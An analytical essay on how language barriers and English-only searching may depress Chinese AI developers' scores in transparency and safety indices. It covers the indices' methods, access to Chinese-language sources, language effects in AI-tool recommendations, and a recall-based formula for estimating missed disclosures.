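# English-language sources and the comparison of Chinese and Western AI developers

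## How AI developers are compared from public documents

Companies that build large AI models publish technical reports, usage policies, test results and statements about the risks they watch for. Outside researchers collect these documents, check each company against the same list of questions, and publish the answers side by side, often with a score. Such a comparison is usually called an index, and each question is called an indicator. Chinese developers tend to score well below the leading American ones. But some of what they publish exists only in Chinese, and some of what they report goes to regulators and may never reach the public. A team that searches mainly in English can therefore judge a company to be more secretive than it is. It is unclear how much of the gap in scores this explains.

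Disclosure means information about a model, product or company that the developer makes public. A regulatory report is information that a developer must give to a government body, whether or not the public sees it. One example is the Chinese filing (bei'an, 备案), in which a provider submits a service or algorithm to the authorities. A safety framework is a company document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. Chinese developers are those headquartered in mainland China, and Western developers are those headquartered in North America or Europe.

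### Why outsiders rely on documents

Few people outside an AI company can watch it train or test a model, so outsiders rely mostly on documents. Legislators use them to hold companies to their promises. When Google was late in publishing the model card (a short document on a model's properties and test results) for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers challenged the company over its public commitments, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Lawmakers have also used transparency indices. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 2023, influenced the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, according to its own makers, Wan, Klyman and colleagues, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

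*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a transparency score. The score averages 28.4 for the 18 US models, 25.6 for the 16 European models and 25.6 for the five Chinese models. The paper includes a warning that these samples are small and uneven.

News outlets and researchers repeat the results of these comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reached general readers through reports such as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The New York Times, Reuters and the South China Morning Post covered the previous edition. Researchers also reuse findings from earlier comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the whole field, repeats the finding that model transparency fell in 2025. Readers of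 such coverage are two steps away from the original documents and cannot tell if a search missed one.

### The shared steps, and three indices

These comparisons all follow similar steps. A team chooses the companies, usually those with the most capable or most widely used models, and decides on the indicators. It collects documents from sources such as company websites, code repositories and research papers, and sometimes sends the companies a questionnaire. People then score or record the findings, and the companies get some chance to correct them. The companies' answers and corrections are called the company response. Language can affect any of these steps, but it affects collection most directly because scorers can only score the material they are given.

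The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company tells the public about its flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other products build. Wan and colleagues, a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, use 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point: 34 on what goes into the model (data, labor, computing power), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Companies earn points for disclosure rather than good conduct. For example, a developer that trains on a rented cluster can earn the point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the cloud company that has it. The team approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and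 indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and discussed the remaining 138. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week for a first reply.

The Future of Life Institute's Safety Index of July 2026 grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and deploy AI. It uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the domains in their own fields, giving each company a letter grade per domain. The letters are converted to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the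 average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

The experts weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot work out how much a single overlooked document changed a company's result. That effect can be calculated in the Transparency Index, where overlooking a document that would have satisfied one indicator lowers the company's score by one point.

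The third index compares products rather than companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as operating a browser with limited human involvement. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that were sufficiently autonomous, open to the public, usable for general purposes, and either popular or made by a significant developer. They filled in 45 fields for each product, using only public information and running no tests. Seven of the researchers each annotated certain fields across all the products, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The index gives no total scores, so it does not rank the products. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of 30 sent substantive comments.

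Two of the Agent Index's definitions differ from those above. It classifies developers by place of incorporation, and so counts five of the 30 as Chinese. It also counts some broader documents, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, as safety frameworks.

None of the three appears to have a newer edition as of early December 2026. The project page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 results, and the AI Agent Index site is labeled "Updated 2025 Edition". The Future of Life Institute's home page still lists the summer edition. The institute has published an edition roughly every six months since mid-2025, so the next one may be out soon.

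### The Chinese developers and their scores

Eight Chinese developers come up in these indices, as companies scored, as makers of products or as companies that the teams approached:

- DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds, releases its models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models, also with open weights. The Safety Index lists it as Alibaba Cloud.
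- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and the agent AutoGLM. It did not reply to the Transparency Index team.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the agent UI-TARS.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi assistant.
- MiniMax makes MiniMax Agent.
- Baidu, best known for its search engine, declined to take part in the Transparency Index.
- 01.AI, a start-up, also declined.

Only the first three have an overall score anywhere. The table lists them alongside the Western developers, using transparency figures from Wan and colleagues and safety figures from the Future of Life Institute.

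| Developer | Headquarters | Transparency Index, December 2025 (0 to 100) | Safety Index, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 0.87 (D-) |
| Z.ai | China | not scored | 0.88 (D-) |
| IBM | US | 95 | not scored |
| Writer | US | 72 | not scored |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | US | 41 | 2.01 (C) |
| Amazon | US | 39 | not scored |
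| OpenAI | US | 35 | 2.28 (C) |
| Meta | US | 31 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Mistral | France | 18 | 0.33 (F) |
| xAI | US | 14 | 0.65 (F) |
| Midjourney | US | 14 | not scored |
| Mean of all companies scored | | 40.69 | 1.27 |

The transparency mean also includes AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that scored 66 points. The safety mean is a simple average of the nine published scores.

The companies in this table do not divide neatly by nationality. On transparency, DeepSeek scores one point above Meta and three below OpenAI, and both Chinese companies score above Mistral, xAI and Midjourney. On safety, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also score above xAI and Mistral, though far below the three leaders. Wan and colleagues put the average for the two Chinese companies at 29, against 36.5 for the American ones excluding IBM. Two companies are a weak basis for any statement about a country. The difference is also only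 seven or eight indicators per company, so a search that missed that many disclosures per company would be enough to produce it.

### What a low score can mean

One indicator in the Transparency Index covers whether a developer discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. A company gets a zero if it has no such policy, if it keeps its policy internal, or if it posted the policy in Chinese on a page that nobody on the index team opened. A Chinese developer's low score could therefore reflect any combination of the company's conduct, a decision not to publish, and a search that missed what the company did publish.

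The Transparency Index measures disclosure, so a zero is correct for a company that keeps its policy internal and wrong only if a published page was overlooked. The Safety Index measures conduct, so an unpublished policy can make its score misleading too. The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. Four of the nine indicators under current harms avoid this problem because they are benchmark results, which come from running the models. In that domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a C-, ahead of Meta's D-. On safety frameworks, where the evidence is what a company has written down, they both received a D-, behind Meta's C-. This is only a hint that documents account for part of the gap, since a model can do well on benchmarks while its maker has no plan for severe risks.

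For the missed documents there is a standard measure. Recall is the share of the relevant documents in existence that a search finds:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ relevant documents that exist

If a developer has published ten documents relevant to an index, six in English and four only in Chinese, a search that finds only the six in English has a recall of 60%. Careful scoring cannot make up for the four missing documents.

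Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the information that exists. A team can run a second, independent search and see what it adds. Wan and colleagues did this with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, for the six companies whose reports they compiled themselves. The agent found information that the human searchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company (13 on average), and it missed information that they had found on 4 to 16 (8 on average). For Alibaba, the count was 16 in each direction. The team merged both sets of findings before scoring, so these misses did not lower any company's score, and extra information on an indicator would not always have earned a point. But the exercise shows that searches miss information about American companies too, even without a language barrier, and that the gaps can affect more indicators than the seven or eight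 that separate the Chinese and American averages. The check cannot detect documents that both searches missed.

An empty result needs careful wording. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that the thing does not exist. They found no information for 227 of their 1,350 fields. Confirming absence requires evidence, such as a company's statement that it has no such policy. A yes-or-no score cannot separate the two cases. When the Transparency Index team searched on a company's behalf and found nothing, it entered a zero, which meant "none found" unless the company confirmed the gap.

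## Where Chinese developers publish, and what outsiders can reach

An outside researcher can miss a Chinese document for three reasons. It may be open to anyone but available only in Chinese, in which case someone who reads Chinese can use it. It may be on a site that blocks foreign visitors, requires a Chinese phone number or keeps its pages out of search engines, in which case reaching it takes an account, a different internet connection or an archived copy. Or the company may never have published it, in which case the only option is to ask the company.

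Most of what Chinese AI developers publish in their own name is easy to access from abroad, and their most technical material is in English. Readers abroad have difficulty mainly with WeChat, government websites and a few databases.

| Channel | Typical contents | Language | Appears in general search engines | Opens from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, GitHub and Hugging Face | Technical reports, code, model weights, licenses | Mostly English | Yes | Yes |
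| ModelScope | Model weights and descriptions | Chinese and English | Partly | Yes |
| Product websites | Terms, privacy policies, notices to users | Chinese, often with an English version | Yes | Usually |
| WeChat public accounts | Announcements, articles, joint commitments | Chinese | Largely not | Yes, with a direct link |
| White papers and sustainability reports | Governance policies, company-wide commitments | Chinese, with English from many listed companies | Usually | Usually |
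| Hong Kong listing documents | Business, finances, risks | English and Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| Journals and the CNKI database | Research articles, theses, standards | Chinese, often with English abstracts | Partly | Full text mostly by subscription |
| Government websites | Rules, registries, policy documents | Chinese | Usually | About half of them |

### Technical reports and model pages

Chinese developers write in English for foreign engineers and scientists as well as Chinese ones. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the size of the model (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, or piece of text), the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the stages of training. AINLP, a WeChat account, translated the report for Chinese readers in an edition with the English and Chinese side by side. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in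 the journal Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has an English supplement with further details of the training.

DeepSeek is one of more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models openly, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025). Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8%. Open release can help researchers at these companies gain standing in the global AI community, which also gives them a reason to write in English. The licenses have also become more permissive. DeepSeek's V3 license of December 2024 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, while R1 came out under the MIT License, which allows almost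 any use.

A team that searches only in English should find most of what these companies say about architecture, benchmark results and licensing. But open weights do not guarantee much documentation. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that few developers anywhere share their training data and code. A technical report also need not cover whistleblowers, incident reporting or plans for severe risks.

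Alibaba launched ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. It matters inside China because users there cannot normally open Hugging Face. Developers often post the same model on both sites, and the two descriptions can differ in language and detail. A careful researcher would check both, although it is unclear how often the ModelScope page adds anything that would count in an index.

### Product sites and their different versions

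The companies publish their terms of use, privacy policies and notices to users on their own websites, which generally load from abroad. The nearest measurement is in *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report by the Berlin think tank MERICS. MERICS tested China's 1,000 most popular websites and 517 much-visited government sites from nine virtual servers around the world and two systems in Germany. On average, 90.7% of the commercial sites were available. Only 2.2% used geo-blocking, which means refusing visitors based on the location of their internet address. Technical problems explained most of the other failures. The sample was not specific to AI companies, but it gives little reason to think that their sites are closed to foreigners.

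Apps are harder to get. Of the 58 Chinese apps with more than 100 million monthly users, MERICS found only 17 (29%) in both the Apple and Google app stores in Germany, partly because China bans Google and many Chinese companies therefore never make a version for its store. This matters for indicators about what users see on screen, because a researcher has to open the product to check them. DeepSeek, for example, warns on its welcome page and beneath the generated text that its answers may be wrong.

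A company's policies can also exist in several versions. One useful case is *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, in which DeepSeek explains to users how its models work. The English version covers several things that indices ask about:

- filters that remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and potentially infringing material from the raw data;
- technical measures to screen out personal information that the data may contain by accident;
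- the possible use of a small amount of user input in later training, with a right to opt out;
- internal risk management, safety assessments and red team testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

DeepSeek's English privacy policy, updated in February 2026, refers readers to this document, so they can find it without knowing any Chinese. The Transparency Index evidently drew on English statements of this kind. On how the company acquires its data, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it uses public information from the internet and datasets licensed from third parties and, more specifically, that V3's base model was trained only on plain web pages and e-books. DeepSeek still scored zero on the indicator for data acquisition. Presumably the statements were too general to earn the point, in which case better searching in English would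 not have helped.

A newspaper quotation hints that DeepSeek's Chinese material differs from the English. When DeepSeek released the document, Chow's South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* quoted the company as saying that it "has always prioritised AI security". The English version has no such sentence, and the closest it comes is a statement that DeepSeek takes the potential risks of AI applications very seriously. The newspaper may have translated a sentence that exists only in Chinese, or it may have quoted a notice that accompanied the release. Either way, such a general assurance would be unlikely to earn a point in any index, and a single phrase is weak evidence that the Chinese version discloses more.

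Even two English versions of a company's terms can differ. DeepSeek has separate documents for the United Kingdom, where it uses the name DSeek. The general terms of use (DeepSeek, 2026) and the *DSeek Terms of Use* (DeepSeek, 2026) are both dated March 27, 2026, and open in almost the same words. The terms for developers who build on the models differ more. The general English version (DeepSeek, 2025), last updated on January 20, 2025, names two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, and their affiliates as the platform's owners and operators. The *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (DeepSeek, 2026), which took effect on April 29, 2026, names only the Hangzhou company. A researcher who read only one of these versions could give an outdated or incomplete answer about who runs the service.

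On its help page *开源模型协议条款说明* ("Notes on open-source model license terms"), Alibaba Cloud tells customers in Chinese to comply with each model's license before using the model. For the DeepSeek models listed, the page links to the English-language licenses on Hugging Face. Someone who reads only English could read these legal terms but not the instruction. Moonshot AI has an English privacy policy for Kimi on the product's site.

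These cases suggest that the better-known developers commonly publish English versions of their basic user policies. The Chinese and English versions may not match, so a team should record which one it read and when.

### WeChat

Chinese companies, research institutes and government bodies post articles, usually in Chinese, through public accounts on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Some of these articles are the most convenient source for an important document, and occasionally the only source.

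In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues counted a developer as significant if, for example, it had signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises Chinese companies made in 2024. They cite a WeChat post about these commitments by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

Anyone with the link to a WeChat article can normally open it in a browser without an account, but the link is hard to find. Bloomberg's *Tencent Blames WeChat Access for Search Engines on Loophole* reported in October 2021 that readers could find such articles only by searching inside the app or on Sogou, a smaller search engine that Tencent controls. The articles did not appear on Baidu, China's leading search engine, so the barrier affected Chinese users too. That month, some articles briefly appeared on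 Google and Bing. Deng reported in the South China Morning Post that Tencent blamed a loophole in its robots protocol, the instructions that tell search engines which pages they may visit, and said it had fixed the problem. Tencent may have changed its rules in the five years since, so a team should test this before relying on it.

A Chinese-language query in Google could therefore miss a WeChat post as easily as an English one. Searching inside the app is the practical solution, but it requires an account. MERICS found that WeChat asked new users to name an existing user who could verify them. People without contacts on the app could do this only by paying an intermediary. Once registered, a foreigner should be able to see most of the app's content. Users with foreign phone numbers can view public accounts registered with either Chinese or foreign numbers, according to NATO StratCom COE,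 a research center in Riga. Users of Weixin, the mainland version, cannot see accounts registered with foreign numbers.

### Company reports and Hong Kong listing documents

Annual sustainability reports and white papers are easy to overlook because their titles often do not mention AI safety. A large company may describe its ethics committee, data protection rules or complaint procedures in a report that covers all its businesses, not only AI. White papers, which companies sometimes write with research institutes, are more likely to be published only in Chinese.

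Stock exchange rules make some of this material available in English. Companies that list in Hong Kong must publish a prospectus in English and Chinese that describes the business, its finances and its main risks. The exchange posts these documents on its website. Listed companies must also report every year on environmental, social and governance matters. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in Hong Kong, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax listed there in January 2026. An index team can read the listing documents of all four without knowing Chinese.

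Zhipu's English name on the exchange is Knowledge Atlas Technology, so a search of the exchange's records for "Zhipu" or "Z.ai" might not find the company. A prospectus is written for investors, so it can help with questions about ownership, spending, legal risks and dependence on suppliers, but it does not replace a safety framework or test results. DeepSeek has no prospectus.

### Journals and databases

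The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic portal, holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly publications published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). On April 1, 2023, CNKI cut off foreign users from some of its databases. California Digital Library's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension* attributed the change to an audit of compliance with Chinese cross-border data laws, focusing on dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics.

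The restrictions were narrower than some headlines suggested. CrossAsia, a German library service for Asian studies, told its users that the journal database was not affected. East View, a company that distributes CNKI abroad, published a *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which distinguished databases that had disappeared entirely from those where users could still read abstracts but not download the full text. In an update, East View listed the databases available again as of April 2024, which included theses, dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and Chinese standards, but not patents. Stanford Libraries also reported that access to dissertations and theses had returned that month.

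The main obstacles to using CNKI to compare AI developers are now price and language. A university team probably has a subscription, but a small nonprofit may not. The articles are also more likely to be about a company than written by one. For example, *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (Wu, 2025) discusses DeepSeek's open-source strategy, but Wu works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The article is also available outside CNKI with an English title and citation, so an English search could find it, though the reader would need the Chinese text translated.

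Losing access to company databases may matter more. Services such as Qichacha, which compile information on Chinese companies, help researchers establish who owns and controls a developer. Qichacha accepts only Chinese phone numbers for registration, according to MERICS. Aiqicha, a similar service from Baidu, has a notice on its website that it does not currently support access from outside mainland China.

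### Government websites

Chinese regulators publish their rules and lists of approved AI services on government websites, which are much harder to open from abroad than commercial ones. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) has the fullest measurements of this. The Great Firewall keeps people in China from seeing much of the foreign internet, while the "reverse" firewall refers to Chinese authorities keeping foreigners from seeing Chinese sites.

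In November 2025 Brussee tested all 13,508 official government websites through home internet connections in 14 places, with Shanghai as the baseline. Each site got three 15-second attempts. From Shanghai, 91.3% opened normally, compared with 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. Elsewhere the share ranged from 46.7% (the Netherlands) to 49.7% (South Africa), which is 42 to 45 percentage points lower than from Shanghai.

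Only a minority of these failures were clearly deliberate. From American addresses, 8.3% of the sites (1,125) openly blocked the visitor, by refusing the request or by making the site's address impossible to look up outside China. Another 39% timed out. Brussee traced one such request from the Netherlands to a provincial office in Shaanxi. It reached China quickly, moved between data centers in Guangdong, Beijing and Shanxi, and then got lost. This suggests poor connections more than policy, as does the fact that time-outs were most common on local sites in remote regions and less common on those of national bodies. Some of the sites that timed out may also block foreigners, so Brussee estimates that up to 10.5% of sites could be blocking them deliberately.

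The earlier MERICS test found that 74% of government sites were available from abroad, a much higher share than Brussee found. This is probably mainly because MERICS tested 517 of the most visited sites, while Brussee included thousands of small local ones. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for a researcher who needs national AI regulations, but the lower one is a safer guide for someone looking for a provincial announcement. Some provinces are worse than others, and Anhui has consistently blocked foreign addresses since October 2022. The Supreme People's Court has also blocked foreign access to the Chinese version of its site since September 2023.

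A page that blocks foreign visitors can appear to be broken. All the websites of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, returned an ordinary server error to foreign visitors while working normally in China. A local site in Zhejiang showed foreign visitors a message that their address had been blocked over a suspected attack, even if that address had never been used to visit the site before. A researcher who sees such an error should try again from Hong Kong or ask someone in mainland China to open the page before entering "none found".

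### Pages that disappear, and documents nobody published

Some pages disappear between the researcher's search and the reader's attempt to check them. On July 12, 2023, MERICS tested 3,863 links to documents that party and state bodies had published in 2021, and only 78% still worked. In most of the other cases, the whole website was inaccessible or had changed its structure, and some of the documents may have survived at another address. In 2% of cases, the site worked as before but the document was gone, which suggests that someone removed it.

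Comparable figures for AI companies' pages do not seem to exist, and counts of censored articles are a poor substitute. China Digital Times' *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026), a monthly tally of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, recorded 39 in November 2026 and 2,785 in the archive as a whole. It gives no total to compare these numbers with, so they don't show the rate of deletion. The main topics that month were also far from AI policy. They were a prison sentence over unpaid wages, a detention by police from another province and an academic's suicide. A team can protect itself against lost pages with little effort by archiving its sources, as Staufer and colleagues did for every web source that their index links to.

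No search technique can find a document that was never published. Chinese policy documents have serial numbers, though, so outsiders can at least estimate how many are missing. If numbers 5 and 7 are public and number 6 is not, number 6 is probably being withheld. MERICS used such gaps to calculate that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its top-level documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. Government disclosure rules do not cover Communist Party bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, a central regulator of AI.

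Companies do not number their internal policies, so outsiders cannot tell how many are unpublished, but a company's own statements sometimes show that something is missing. DeepSeek writes that it carries out safety assessments and red team testing, but the document in which it says this contains no results, no description of the tests and no threshold for withholding a model. The results may appear in another document, perhaps in Chinese, or DeepSeek may not have published them. An index team can find out only by searching the Chinese channels and then asking the company.

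## How missing sources change who is compared and how they score

A team chooses which companies or products to compare before it collects documents. A developer the team never finds gets no score, and readers of the index cannot tell that it is missing. Searching in Chinese can turn up more companies and documents, but it cannot change what the indicators measure.

### Who gets onto the list

The 2025 AI Agent Index describes its selection in unusual detail. To find candidates, Staufer and colleagues queried the research modes of three American AI tools, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They checked the resulting 95 candidates against the previous edition and two other lists of agents, and also consulted two experts on the Chinese industry. The paper mentions multilingual search terms, but the discovery prompts it prints are all in English. One of them asked for products that are widely used,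 come from notable companies or are much discussed. An AI tool asked this in English will probably draw mostly on English-language discussion.

A candidate also had to pass at least one of three tests of its impact:

- **Public interest:** at least 10,000 Google searches, or at least 20,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- **Market value:** a developer worth at least $1 billion.
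- **Importance of the developer:** a place in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, membership of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), or a signature on either the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit or China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

People in China cannot normally use Google, so the search count leaves out most of the interest in a product that is popular mainly there. The team used another AI prompt to generate the search terms. The prompt's examples are all English phrases, such as "perplexity comet browser", but Chinese users may know a product by a Chinese name.

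The other qualifying tests reduce this disadvantage. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI are each worth far more than $1 billion, so they qualify regardless of how often people search for them on Google. The disadvantage is greatest for a smaller Chinese company that has many users at home but is valued below $1 billion and has signed neither set of commitments. An American company of the same size and popularity could qualify through its Google searches.

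At least 12 of the candidates come from mainland Chinese developers, including three from ByteDance and two from Tencent. Five of the mainland Chinese products made the final list of 30. The English prompts and the two experts evidently turned up the best-known names. The candidates include nothing from Huawei or the speech-technology company iFlytek, though it is unclear whether either had a product that would have qualified.

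The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index covered only systems described in English and acknowledged that relatively few came from non-Western developers. Of its 67 systems, 45 (67%) came from the United States. Although the 2025 edition added Mandarin sources, the American share did not fall; it was 21 of 30 (70%). This comparison is weak because the 2025 edition also set stricter requirements for products and defined a developer's country differently.

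That definition matters for Manus, an agent whose makers started out in China. The 2025 edition uses place of incorporation, so it counts Manus under the Cayman Islands. Alibaba's listed parent company is also incorporated there, so a developer's classification can depend on which legal entity a researcher looks up. Manus and Moonshot AI tied for the least safety information of any product, with public information in only one of eight safety fields. Counting Manus as Chinese would therefore lower the Chinese average.

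The other two indices choose companies rather than products, and language probably plays a smaller part. The 2025 Transparency Index was the first edition to include any Chinese developers, and Wan and colleagues scored only two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which they chose as leading ones. The Future of Life Institute started with the rankings on Arena, where users vote between different models' answers, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten. The average safety score of the three Chinese companies is 0.74, and it would be about 0.88 without DeepSeek. In a group of three, one decision about whom to include can change the average more than several overlooked documents.

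### What AI tools name in English and in Chinese

Teams increasingly use AI tools to draw up their lists, so it matters whether the same question gets different answers in different languages. The most relevant test is *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026). Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, a company that tracks which products AI coding agents recommend and shows vendors the results. In July 2026 they put 60 questions about software tools to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each question in both English and Chinese, with several software projects as context. All requests came from American internet addresses.

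| Model | Answers recommending a China-domestic vendor, asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 32.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.7% | 49.3% |

These figures are shares of answers with at least one such vendor among the main recommendations, not shares of all recommendations. Answers in Chinese recommended more tools on average (2.1, against 1.5 in English), which gave them more chances to include a Chinese one. Western tools still made up 63% to 76% of the recommendations in Chinese.

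One group of questions, about which company's language model to build on, is close to the problem of choosing AI developers. In English, Kimi K3 recommended Claude most often (57% of answers) and never recommended its own maker. In Chinese, it recommended DeepSeek in 80% of answers. Claude Sonnet 5, running in Anthropic's own coding tool, recommended Anthropic every time in both languages. Using a Chinese model is therefore not enough to get Chinese names when the question is in English, and translating the question into Chinese does not help with every model.

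These results warrant caution because Ong and Vikati chose only categories with a serious Chinese alternative and wrote the translations themselves, without using native speakers as a source. The Chinese answers were also often tailored to a user assumed to be in China. In Kimi K3's explanation, DeepSeek was easy to access and pay for there, while Claude and OpenAI were not. Local access matters less when the request is for the world's most significant AI agents, so the effect on an index could be smaller.

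In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) tested the language of a question separately from the place where it was asked, using 234 runs of ChatGPT in August 2026 with connections in Germany, Norway, Turkey and Estonia. When asked about accounting software in the country's official language, ChatGPT named a global product in only one of 24 runs. When asked in English, it named no local product in any of the 12 runs from Istanbul and Tallinn. Location also mattered, and a question in Turkish from Berlin mostly brought up German suppliers, in an answer written in Turkish. A researcher who types a Chinese question in Boston might likewise get advice for Chinese speakers in America. But Ong and Vikati used American connections and still got Chinese vendors, so tools may differ in how they use location.

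The effect also depends on the subject. For project management software, ChatGPT named no domestic supplier in any language, although Germany has several. Żatuchin suggests that accounting software differs because national tax rules govern accounting. The study did not test Chinese, and most of its comparisons rest on six runs each.

A larger project, *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), collected 35,640 responses from three models about 66 brands in twelve European languages. Żatuchin, describing what appears to be the same project, reports that asking in a brand's home language raises its share of recommendations, more for local companies than for multinationals. If Chinese AI companies follow this pattern, models asked in English are less likely to leave out Alibaba than a start-up known mainly in China.

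The choice of model can matter even when the question stays in English. Huang, Situ and Ye (2026), in *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, asked about 30 brands in English only. Three Chinese models mentioned the brand 88.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. One brand, the collaboration platform Zhizibianjie, appeared in 65.6% of the Chinese models' answers and in none of the other models' answers. The researchers work for a consultancy also called Zhizibianjie. They attribute the gap to training data, but they did not vary the data, so this remains a guess. Ong and Vikati found that Chinese and American models gave similar recommendations in English, but they tested different models and measured recommendations, and a model can mention a brand without recommending it.

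All the researchers named in these tests have ties to companies with an interest in how AI tools present brands, and none of the tests asked for a list of AI developers. The tests still give a team good reason to repeat its discovery questions in Chinese, using at least one Chinese model, and to ask each question more than once. In Żatuchin's study, ChatGPT's top recommendation changed across six identical runs for four of the six questions, so a name missing from one answer may appear in the next.

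### How missed documents lower a score

For a company that is on the list, simple arithmetic gives the effect of missed documents. Suppose that each qualifying disclosure earns one point, as in the Transparency Index. Let T be the number of qualifying disclosures the company has made, and e the share of them available in English. The rest exist only in Chinese. Let r_E be the team's recall for the English disclosures and r_C its recall for the Chinese-only ones. If the team awards no points by mistake, the observed score is:

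observed score = T × (e × r_E + (1 − e) × r_C)

Suppose a company has 50 qualifying disclosures worth one point each, 35 in English and 15 only in Chinese. A team that finds 90% of the English disclosures and half of the Chinese-only ones will give the company 31.5 + 7.5 = 39 points. Of the 11 points lost, 7.5 are for Chinese-only disclosures and 3.5 are for English ones.

Losing points does not always change the ranking. Suppose that a Chinese developer has made more qualifying disclosures than a Western one, with totals T_C and T_W. Everything from the Western developer is in English, and the team has the same English recall for both companies. The Western developer will wrongly come out ahead if:

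T_W × r_E > T_C × (e × r_E + (1 − e) × r_C)

Dividing both sides by T_C × r_E and rearranging gives:

(1 − e) × (1 − r_C ÷ r_E) > 1 − T_W ÷ T_C

A Chinese developer that is truly ahead will be ranked behind a Western one if weaker Chinese recall lowers its score by more than its lead, with both measured as shares of its own true total. The loss is the share of its disclosures that are only in Chinese, multiplied by how far Chinese recall falls short of English recall. Suppose the true totals are 40 and 36, so the lead is 10%. If a quarter of the Chinese developer's disclosures are only in Chinese, and the team finds everything in English but half of the Chinese-only material, the loss is 12.5% and the Chinese developer scores 35 against 36. If the team found three-quarters of the Chinese-only material, the loss would be about 6%, and the order would be right.

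Missing sources affect the ranking only through the ratio between the two recall rates. A team that finds 60% of the documents in each language undercounts both totals but still ranks the developers correctly. If the Western developer really has disclosed more, overlooking Chinese documents exaggerates the gap but cannot reverse the order.

### How much the Transparency Index would have to have missed

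Given an observed score, the formula can also give the number of documents a team must have missed. In the simplest case, a team finds everything in English and nothing that is only in Chinese, so r_E = 1 and r_C = 0. The observed score is then T × e, and the missed share is 1 − (observed score / true score). The table applies this to the two Chinese companies in the Transparency Index.

| If the company's true score were | Share missed for Alibaba (observed score 26) | Share missed for DeepSeek (observed score 32) |
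|---|---|---|
| 35 (same as OpenAI) | 26% | 9% |
| 36.5 (American average without IBM) | 29% | 12% |
| 40.69 (mean of all 13 companies) | 36% | 21% |
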